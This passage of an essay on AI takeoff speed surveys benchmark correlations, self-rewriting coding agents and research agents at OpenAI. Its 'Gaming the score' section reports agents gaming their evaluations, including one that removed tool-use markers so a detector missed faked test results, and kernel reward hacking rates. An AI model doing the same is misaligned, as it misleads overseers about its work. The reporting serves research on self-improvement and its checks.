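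More importantly, it concedes that the period before the explosion could be long. If reinforcement learning continues to transfer badly, developers may have to build training data for most parts of AI research before they can automate it.

### General-purpose models and new proteins

Many of 2026's specialised results came from general-purpose models. Claude, which got most of the credit for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also answers everyday questions and writes ordinary software. In November OpenAI announced a result in biology, in *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. A protein is a chain of small chemical units, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Designing one that will attach to a chosen target, for example to block a signal that helps a cancer, had been a job for specialised AI.

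OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach to each. The model wrote code that generated suitable shapes. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, proposed an amino acid sequence for each shape, and other specialised models helped choose which designs to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 of the designs in a laboratory and that 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. One target accounted for more than half of the successes, and another for only one. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, though these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing.

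OpenAI's general models outperformed a specialist model on one protein task but fell far behind another specialist on a second. In a computer test of building proteins around a required fragment, OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But when an internal model had to predict a protein's complete structure from its sequence, it averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the specialised ESMFold2 averaged 0.93, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*.

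This result counts against the idea that each new field needs its own AI system. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because the models could have learned biology from their training text without help from practice at mathematics or code. Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce protein data they have seen, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarizes a report in *Nature*. OpenAI's best evidence against simple copying is a pair of sequences that the model proposed for one new shape. They differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of attaching to the target. Protein design also has much more in common with the verifiable domains than with deciding which disease to work on, since software can score a design in advance and a laboratory can test hundreds of them.

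### What a shared factor in test scores can show

Benchmarks offer broader evidence, because a model that does well on one usually does well on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to describe each model's ability with a single number:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model *m*, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100% and passes through 50% when capability equals difficulty. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, uses the same approach.

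Other methods give similar results. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.68 even for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks to a single factor.

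A single general ability would produce this pattern, but so would several other factors. Newer models usually have better algorithms, more data and more computing power, so a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. Including both models in the analysis raises the correlation between test scores even if the tests measure unrelated skills.

Developers may also be working on every skill separately, because customers want them all. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "contingent" world and contrasts it with a "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives every skill. The paper points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but it finds a hint of the contingent one in a second, weaker factor. Models that scored high on this factor were good at agentic tasks and poor at vision and advanced mathematics,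 and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Claude was proving major theorems by late 2026, which could mean that the coding practice eventually transferred or that Anthropic also trained it on mathematics.

Hanson's stock of separate tools would also produce a shared factor in test scores. If there are 1,000 independent skills and each test uses a random 700 of them, any two tests have about 490 skills in common. Their scores would then correlate at 490/700, or 0.7, even without any general ability. This is close to the median correlation Epoch AI found.

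A shared factor is also little help in predicting how well AI would do on something nobody has tested. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's capability at 2.65. With a slope of 1, the formula predicts a score of 66% on a test of difficulty 2 and 3% on a test of difficulty 6. Without any results, nobody knows which difficulty is right. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, and at that rate they would reach any given score on the harder test about seven years later than on the easier one. These estimates also assume that the untested ability lies on the same scale as the others.

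The choice of tests makes this worse. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general cover only part of economically useful work. Work that is vague, slow or expensive to judge is hard to benchmark for the same reasons it is hard to train on. The high correlations therefore come mostly from tasks where the case for transfer was already strongest.

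### When the gap would keep takeoff slow

For the gap to keep takeoff slow, AI research must depend on some ability that training on checkable tasks does not produce, directly or through transfer. The ability might be choosing which question to pursue, or noticing that an impressive result comes from a mistake in the experiment. There must also be no easy substitute for it. If AI can test 1,000 ideas and keep the ones that work, choosing ideas badly hardly matters. And the gap must last for years, even while AI that is superhuman at mathematics and programming searches for better ways to learn.

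It looks easier to train AI to do AI research than most other work. A program can read the loss from a training run, so much of the research can be checked automatically, though often at high cost. Forethought adds that AI companies do this research themselves, so they can study each failure closely and design training to correct it. AI agents still fail at many research tasks, but further training might fix those failures.

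Reed thinks general ability would arrive slowly even if AI could do all AI research, because AI would have to learn most other work by doing it. If he is right, takeoff could be slow even without a gap in AI's research skills. But automated researchers would be trying to remove that delay the whole time, and Reed himself estimates the delay would last several years. A gap in AI's research skills would be a longer-lasting obstacle, because it would also slow the search for better learning methods.

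An experiment could test for such a gap. A developer could train several generations of a model by reinforcement learning only on mathematics and code, then have each one rank 50 proposed AI experiments by how useful the results will be. Experienced researchers would rank the same list, and the developer would then run all 50. If the models' rankings improved with each generation and overtook the researchers', training on checkable tasks would be supplying at least this part of research judgement. If the rankings stayed poor while the same models kept getting better at mathematics, that would be good evidence for the gap. AI would refute the condition more directly if it found a method that learned unfamiliar jobs from as little data as people need, with nobody choosing its ideas or judging its results. More proofs or a higher capability index would not settle the question.

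## Can AI systems already rewrite and improve their own code?

Since at least 2025, AI systems have been rewriting parts of their own code and scoring better afterwards. The implications for takeoff depend on which part they change and who decides that the change is an improvement. A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called the scaffold. The scaffold controls what input the model receives, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. An agent's "own code" can mean the scaffold, the code that trains the model, including the architecture (the design of the neural network), or the kernels (small low-level programs that do the heavy arithmetic on chips). Changing the training data or the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) also changes the system, though neither is code in the usual sense.

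### A machine that needs proof

The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also has a set of axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its utility, a formula for how well things are going. The searcher works through pairs of a possible rewrite and a possible proof until it can prove that

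$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the current code and go on searching})$$

Then the machine runs the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher. The right-hand side covers every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so a rewrite that passes is the best choice available, given the axioms. The machine therefore can't get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

The demand for proof also made the design impractical. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. Some proofs would be easy, such as showing that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth a negligible delay. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that giving a coding agent a new tool for running tests might help or might confuse the model, depending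 on its training and the task. A proof would need axioms that described how a huge neural network behaves on software projects it has not yet seen, and nobody knows how to write those.

Later researchers replaced the proof with a test. That made self-rewriting programs possible to build, but it removed the guarantee that each rewrite was an improvement, since a rewrite can pass a test by luck or by cheating.

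### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues began with a simple coding agent that could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each round, their system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read records of that agent's failures and suggested one general improvement. The agent then edited its own code to make it, and the system scored the new version on a coding test. The archive kept every version that could still edit code, even those with low scores, because a later version might build on them.

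After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. In a second run, the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the changes were the kind a competent engineer would make, such as replacing one passage of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. The language models, the tests and the rules for picking agents from the archive stayed fixed.

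The Polyglot run also shows how selection exaggerates gains. On the 50 tasks the system used to compare agents, the score rose by 24 percentage points, but on the full benchmark it rose by only 16.5. The improvement was still real, and it carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the rewritten one solved 59.5%.

In a control run where the original agent made all the edits, progress came early and then tapered off. When each new version edited itself, progress continued. This suggests a feedback loop in which the agents got better at making improvements as well as at solving tasks. However, the first agent had to rewrite an entire file to change one line, so its editing was easy to improve. A similar gain would be harder to get from a well-built agent.

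### Faster training at Google and at home

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on code that people choose for it. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, a person writes the instructions, supplies a working program and provides an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models propose changes, the evaluator runs them, and the best programs become starting points for the next round.

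Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up a kernel used to train its Gemini models by 23%, which shortened their training by 1%. Those figures imply that the kernel took only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel used in many language models, by up to 32.5%. Google Cloud credits it with a better way to schedule work in data centres, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power. People still checked some of the results. According to VentureBeat, Google's chip designers confirmed that one proposed circuit change was correct before putting it into a new design.

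Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so this is a case of AI helping to build its successor. A 1% saving is far too small to produce an intelligence explosion by itself. The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind says optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried something similar with much less computing power. He gave a coding agent the training code for a small language model and left it running for two days. The agent repeatedly changed the code, trained the model briefly and measured how well it predicted unseen text, keeping only the changes that improved the predictions. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports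 that the time needed to match the quality of GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, and that one chip could run about 12 experiments an hour. At that rate, 700 experiments would take about 58 hours on a single chip, which a hobbyist could afford.

A second round reduced the time to 1.65 hours. Karpathy said on Hacker News that he had told the agent to look for ideas in an existing public project. It produced changes to the architecture as well as the settings, and some of them helped. So the agent could write and test a new design, but a person had told it where to look for ideas.

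The agent did not improve itself. It made a separate small model train faster, and Karpathy wrote the agent's instructions and set its target. For this work to produce a better AI researcher, a laboratory would have to find that the same techniques worked on a frontier model and then use that model to do the next round of research.

### Weco's eight-day run

On 14 July 2026 the company Weco AI announced what it called the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). Weco's system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a measurable goal, such as training a more accurate model, and edits the program until it has spent a fixed budget. The agent's grade is its average score on data it never sees. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the research agent's code and past grades and proposes a rewrite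 of that code. The rewritten agent attempts the same tasks on the same budget, and the system adopts the rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days. Seven were good enough to adopt, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs produced two and four successful rewrites. Weco did not publish the total cost, but said the additional runs needed for firmer conclusions would be prohibitively expensive.

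The final version also did well on four outside benchmarks, clearly beating the human-built agent on programming contests and weather forecasting and roughly matching it on two tests of machine-learning research. Much of this came from sensible changes to how it organized its work. It divided its effort among five strategies, whereas the original agent kept refining its best solution. It also read a short summary instead of rereading its entire history at every step, which made its prompts up to 50 times shorter.

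The language models, the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite all stayed fixed during the eight-day run. Weco's human-built agent, which also stayed fixed, proposed all 99 rewrites, so the program being improved never rewrote itself. This makes the run closer to the control run in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment than to the main one.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step by putting the fifth successful version in charge of the outer loop and comparing it with the human-built agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The discovered agent approached its final grade in about 20 steps, while the human-built one took about 40, but the researchers called the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

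Both final grades were also very close to the 0.778 from the original run, so rewriting the scaffold may have achieved nearly all it could with that model and those tasks. It may help better models less. On one machine-learning benchmark, Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 did not clearly do better with the final scaffold than with the original.

### Training data and weights

AI systems already produce some of their own training data in mathematics, where a checker filters it. Without such a filter, training on model output can make models worse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) discusses "model collapse", in which each generation of models trains on more of the output of earlier generations and produces less varied output.

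Training changes a model's weights, but even in reinforcement learning a procedure that people designed makes the changes. A system called GENOME goes a little further by combining and mutating small sets of added weights, much as evolution changes genes, but this is still trial and error. No system in these experiments could inspect its own weights to find and correct a fault.

| Part of the system | What AI has improved | What judged the result |
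|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agent; Weco's research agent | Coding tests; scores on hidden data |
| Training code | Karpathy's small language model | Prediction of unseen text, then training time on a larger model |
| Architecture | Additions in Karpathy's second round | Training time |
| Kernels | One used to train Gemini; FlashAttention | An evaluator supplied by people |
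| Training data | Generated solutions, mainly in mathematics and code | Automatic checkers |
| Weights | Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts | Automatic checkers and other graders |

People chose or built nearly everything in the last column.

### Gaming the score

A self-improvement loop that keeps the highest-scoring agents will also keep agents that score well by cheating. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from faking tool use, such as reporting that tests had passed without running them. To detect this, they had the program insert special markers when it really used a tool, then checked whether the model was imitating the markers in its text. One agent earned a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers, so the detector found nothing even though the agent could still invent results. They had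 told it not to change the markers and had hidden the detector's code. This sort of cheating was more common when they left the code visible.

Weco measured reward hacking, or gaming the score, on a task that its loop had not used for selection. Agents tried to speed up kernels that they could time only in isolation, and the researchers then put those kernels into real training programs. A case counted as reward hacking if the kernel had seemed more than 2% faster but lost over half its speed-up, or crashed, in real use. The rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the human-built agent and 32% for the final agent. There were only 38 cases, so the final and human-built agents differed by about three cases. The definition also includes kernels that worked better in the test than in practice without any gaming.

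The decline is encouraging because nobody had selected for it. But the best agent still produced misleading results in almost a third of cases, and a loop that accepted them would build its next version on false improvements. Hidden data gave Weco some protection. About a quarter of the rewrites it graded and rejected had beaten the current best on the scores the agents could see. If Weco had relied on those scores, it could have adopted changes that made the agent worse.

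Hidden tests don't remove the problem, since a rewrite can do well on them by luck, and the next rewrite then starts from a worse program. People still have to investigate when scores look suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this work in a project that used AlphaEvolve to design safety monitors for Gemini. The researchers would run the system, find that results on separate data lagged behind the score it was optimising, work out why, and run it again.

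*The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge and collaborators, explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish, even if the test is sound. The paper proposes improving the evaluators along with the agents. This could keep progress going, but the new evaluators could also be wrong, and something has to check them.

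All of this makes the loop slower and more expensive. In Weco's experiment, testing a rewrite cost far more than proposing it, even though the tests used tasks that an agent could finish for a few dollars. Testing whether a new training method produces a better frontier model costs vastly more.

### Two sceptical arguments

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote at the end of November that no architecture had ever shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". He argued that in every experiment, modest gains had levelled off after one or two cycles. People also defined what each system could change and what counted as success, and human researchers had devised every major architectural advance of the previous three years.

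El Louadi was already wrong about the one or two cycles when he wrote, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had improved over many rounds. Weco's agent later made seven successive improvements. He was closer to right that self-improvement was not yet sustained, open-ended or autonomous. Eight days or two weeks is a short time for improvement to count as sustained. None of the experiments was open-ended, because people chose the score to be improved in each one. They were autonomous only in that nobody intervened once the run had started. His point about architecture also survives Karpathy's second round, since the agent drew on an existing project.

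Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest why such loops might always level off. They draw on the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that a machine below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while one above it can build machines at least as complex as itself. To reproduce, the machine needs a description of itself. By analogy, they suggest that an AI system can keep improving on its own only if it has an adequate description of itself and can use it to simulate the effects of a change. They call this ability introspection and find no evidence that current language models fully have it. They also cite experiments in which models that revised their own answers without outside feedback stopped improving after a few attempts or got worse.

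Coding agents already meet part of this requirement, since they can read every line of their scaffolds. They can't read their weights in the same way, but neither can the engineers who build better models every few months by trying changes and measuring the results. Karpathy's agent did the same without any understanding of itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe introspection as a candidate condition for complete autonomy in their formal model, which leaves open whether a laboratory full of agents, tests and chips needs it.

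The loop could still be slow if AI systems lack the introspection to predict which rewrites will work. Weco's outer agent had to propose 99 rewrites to find seven worth keeping. A system that could predict the successful ones could skip most of the testing, and even a partial ability would save a lot of time and money.

### Is self-modification still a barrier?

General-purpose AI can already modify its own code in the plainest sense, contrary to the prediction that it would long be unable to. In 2025 a general-purpose model more than doubled the success rate of the agent it was running in by editing that agent's code. AI has also improved the code that trains models and the kernels that run them, including a kernel that Google uses for its own frontier models.

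None of these experiments showed a general system that chose what to improve, judged the result without a test supplied by people, trained a new frontier model and handed the job to a successor that was measurably better at it. Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), says that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own work. The magazine also reports that Anthropic's developers use AI to write more than 80% of their code but still have to check it line by line.

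Some of these gaps may close quickly. Zhang and colleagues left out model training and kept the archive rules fixed largely because changing them would have taken too much computing power, which frontier laboratories have. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that other groups have already built agents that can edit the procedure for making modifications. Extra computing power helps less with judgement, because a system that can't tell real improvements from false ones will spend it on both. Since AI can already rewrite itself, the case for a slow takeoff needs another basis, such as how long AI will need people to judge what counts as an improvement.

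## Which parts of AI research can AI systems still not do alone?

AI agents at the leading laboratories write much of the code, monitor training runs and answer researchers' technical questions. They still can't reliably finish an afternoon's work without help, and people supply most of the main ideas and decide which results to believe. Reliance on people could keep takeoff slow only if their share of the work stays large for years. At OpenAI, agents took over more of the work during 2026.

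### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September study of how the company's researchers use coding agents, and from a November update also titled *Research acceleration*. OpenAI took real jobs that researchers had given the agents, used an AI classifier to judge whether each had succeeded, and grouped them by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out jobs whose outcome was unclear. The human times are estimates, because nobody timed a person doing the same work.

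In the September study, success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs needed at least one human intervention. The November study estimated how often agents succeeded on their own. Between March and October, that rate rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour jobs and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour jobs.

The rate also depended heavily on the type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two that the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

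| Type of work | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and for serving models to users | 25% |

OpenAI's figures don't divide neatly between engineering and science, although people often assume that AI will take over the engineering first and leave the science to humans. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) roughly separates scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses and interpreting unexpected results, from engineers' tasks, such as writing code, fixing bugs and keeping experiments from crashing. Monitoring a run and writing inference code are both engineering, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour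 research tasks* gives success rates of 58% for analysis and only 43% for building research infrastructure. Inference code may be hard because it has to fit into a large private system and run fast, whereas an agent watching a training run mainly has to notice when something goes wrong.

The rise since March is hard to interpret because researchers changed what they delegated. The figures understate the improvement if researchers gave better agents harder jobs, but overstate it if they learned which jobs agents could handle and stopped delegating the rest. OpenAI's September study found that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level work, which suggests that the figures understate the improvement, though the estimated hours should already account for some of this shift.

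Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. This is weak evidence that they can't plan, since a decision to cancel a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may run to 10,000 lines. It does suggest that researchers kept those decisions for themselves.

### Who supplies the ideas

OpenAI also asked its specialists where the main ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had come from. They mostly credited people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training said every main idea had come from people, though AI had helped carry the ideas out. Pretraining specialists had worked out some solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one of them said Codex had suggested important ideas. People may overstate their own contributions,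 so the AI's share could be somewhat larger.

The researchers also thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Tests outside the company support this view. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capability index.

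Anthropic's chart of automation levels likewise shows none of its research tasks at the fully autonomous level. METR investigated the company's research for 11 weeks and found that people were still in control and AI acted mostly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR judged that this assistance had contributed to a large speed-up, and it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. AI can therefore make research much faster before it can do the research alone.

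### What a time horizon measures

METR tracks progress with time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs an AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

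$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta \,\log_2 (h/t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the capability index. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A horizon of 27 hours therefore means that the AI has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person 27 hours. The AI may finish them far sooner, and it can't necessarily do everything a person could do in 27 hours.

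METR (2026) found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

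Nathan Witkin thinks such horizons are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace human workers. His *Against the METR graph* objects that METR estimated human speed from a small and biased sample of people, and it lists differences between the tasks and real work that METR had itself acknowledged. A program could score every task in the original set. None of the tasks involved cooperating or competing with other agents, and few penalised a single mistake heavily or required careful use of a scarce resource. Research at an AI company involves all of these. METR has since added more open-ended tasks, but the 27-hour figure comes from the tasks a program can score.

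### Are horizons inside laboratories only minutes long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam, who also expects superhuman ability to stay confined to verifiable domains, compares these benchmarks with the companies' own data. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart of a single period that the company published with its Gemini Argon model. Naam then uses the models' capability-index scores to estimate their benchmark horizons at the same success rate. These horizons are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. The task lengths in AI 2027, a fast-takeoff scenario from 2025, were more than 100 times too long.

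These gaps are large, even though Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. But comparing his 16 minutes with METR's 27 hours is misleading, because they use different success rates. If three and six hours stand in for the two ranges of task length in OpenAI's October results, METR's formula gives a horizon of about 17 minutes at 80% success, close to Naam's number, and 2.4 hours at 50% success. With both at 50%, METR's figure is about 11 times as long as OpenAI's, rather than the 100 times suggested by the mismatched comparison.

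Part of the gap may come from whose time the studies count. Naam notes that METR's task lengths reflect a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster. If the hours in OpenAI's study describe someone who knows the code as well as OpenAI's own researchers do, a tenfold difference in speed would remove nearly all of the gap at 50% success and reduce the 33-fold gap at 80% to about threefold. But ten is the top of Naam's range, so a good part of the gap probably remains.

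The tasks themselves explain some of the rest. Researchers sometimes make vague or impossible requests, and an agent may fail because a tool breaks. Suppose 15% of jobs fail for such reasons, regardless of their length. The agent must then succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but at only 59% of them to reach 50%. Such failures therefore shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one, and nobody outside the companies knows how common they are.

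The laboratory data mainly show that agents are unreliable. They can often do two-hour jobs but fail at too many 20-minute ones. How much this slows research depends on how easily someone can spot the failures. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time and gets three independent attempts will succeed at least once in 84% of cases, which is good enough if a program can pick out the right answer. But three attempts by one model tend to share the same mistakes, and much of the work has no such program. TechRadar reports that jobs that looked finished could contain errors that took people substantial effort to correct. People therefore still have to check even the short jobs.

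Naam acknowledges that exponential growth can close large gaps quickly. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, and a hundredfold gap is fewer than seven. If agents inside laboratories are 33 times below today's benchmark level, they would reach it in about 18 months at METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or about three years at the older pace of seven months. If they are 100 times below, they would take about two years at the latest pace or four at the older one.

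His stronger argument is that horizons inside OpenAI are growing much more slowly than those on benchmarks. OpenAI's published figures appear to support this at an 80% success rate but not at 50%. By the same rough method, the 50% horizon rose from 54 minutes in March to 2.4 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 17. At that pace, it would double about every 19 months, and five doublings would take eight years. This last estimate is fragile because the published percentages are rounded, so the true doubling time could be six months, or the horizon could even have shrunk. But Naam had monthly data and also found slow growth at 80% success between June and October.

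If the slow growth at 80% is real, people could spend many years checking AI's research even as the agents' best results keep improving. This difference in growth rates matters much more than the size of today's gap.

### The work between tasks

An agent that could do every task on a researcher's list might still be unable to replace the researcher. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI will have to learn much of its work inside real organisations, argued this in a September 2026 note about the work between tasks. Similarly, Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real tasks connect to other tasks and that their goals shift.

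Suppose a researcher asks an agent why a new training method has stopped improving a model, and the agent correctly finds that some of the test questions leaked into the training data. The leak may also mean that last month's good result was false, that two colleagues are building on a mistake, and that the team should give its chips to another project. The researcher didn't ask about any of this, so someone has to see that the answer matters to other people's work and change the plan.

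This is a good objection to counting tasks. If agents finish 46% of the jobs that researchers hand over, they have not automated 46% of the research, because the count leaves out the jobs that researchers keep. The objection is less convincing against a long time horizon, because a job that takes a person several days includes many smaller ones, and the agent must choose them and combine the results. But benchmark tasks with checkable answers have a fixed goal, so even a very long one doesn't test whether an agent would notice that the goal was wrong.

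Nathan Lambert gives a broader version of the argument in *Lossy self-improvement*, which he wrote for his newsletter, Interconnects, soon after Karpathy's experiment with automated research. He accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development and that many gains will follow. But he thinks a fast takeoff requires a loop that runs without people, produces bigger improvements each time and doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to prevent all three, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

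The first source of friction is that agents are best at improving one number at a time. Karpathy's agent reduced a small model's prediction error, but people don't always find a model with lower error more useful. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in getting it without damaging the model's other abilities. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which he considers a very different skill from optimising a single score. He recalls that "AutoML", software that searched for better network designs, generated enthusiasm while he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022 but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers soon.

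The second is that extra agents help less and less. Lambert appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

Here *p* is the share of the work that agents can divide among themselves, and *n* is the number of agents. If *p* is 80%, ten agents make the project 3.6 times faster, while 1,000 agents make it only 5 times faster. Agents built on the same model also tend to try similar things. Lambert says that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but that few people could make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful jobs a day.

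OpenAI's researchers have already passed the low end of that range. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over 10% had at least 16. OpenAI's September study included agents started by other agents in such counts, so people were not thinking up every job themselves. This weakens the claim that human attention limits the number of useful agents, but it doesn't show that the sixteenth agent added much.

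Lambert's last source of friction is that people will always decide which projects get the money and chips. He doesn't think this slows research much. It is also the easiest of the three for a company to remove, since managers could let AI allocate more computing power if they trusted its choices. His first argument is the strongest, because it identifies a skill that agents lack and that no program can easily grade. But it is about current models. Lambert expects this era of lossy self-improvement to last for "a few years", which is too short to make takeoff slow unless something else slows progress afterwards.

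### How long might people keep their edge?

Some people at AI labs doubt that even the human advantage in ideas will last. One of OpenAI's pretraining specialists believed they were still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last. The remark carries some weight because researchers had already begun to credit AI with important ideas in pretraining.

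OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, gives a reason to expect sudden change. The company had tried its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began once a model's pretraining loss had fallen far enough. Deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, so a model might also find many of those ideas quickly. The post says a similar burst of advances in pretraining could conceivably begin as soon as 2027. It also reports that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, but it attributes most of the company's acceleration in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing.

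Mathematics may be a poor guide to AI research. According to the post, deep learning relies more on experiments, and a small experiment may give the wrong answer about a large model. Still, models went from modest help in mathematics to major theorems in months, which undermines the common assumption that AI must take over the routine parts of a field before it can contribute original ideas.

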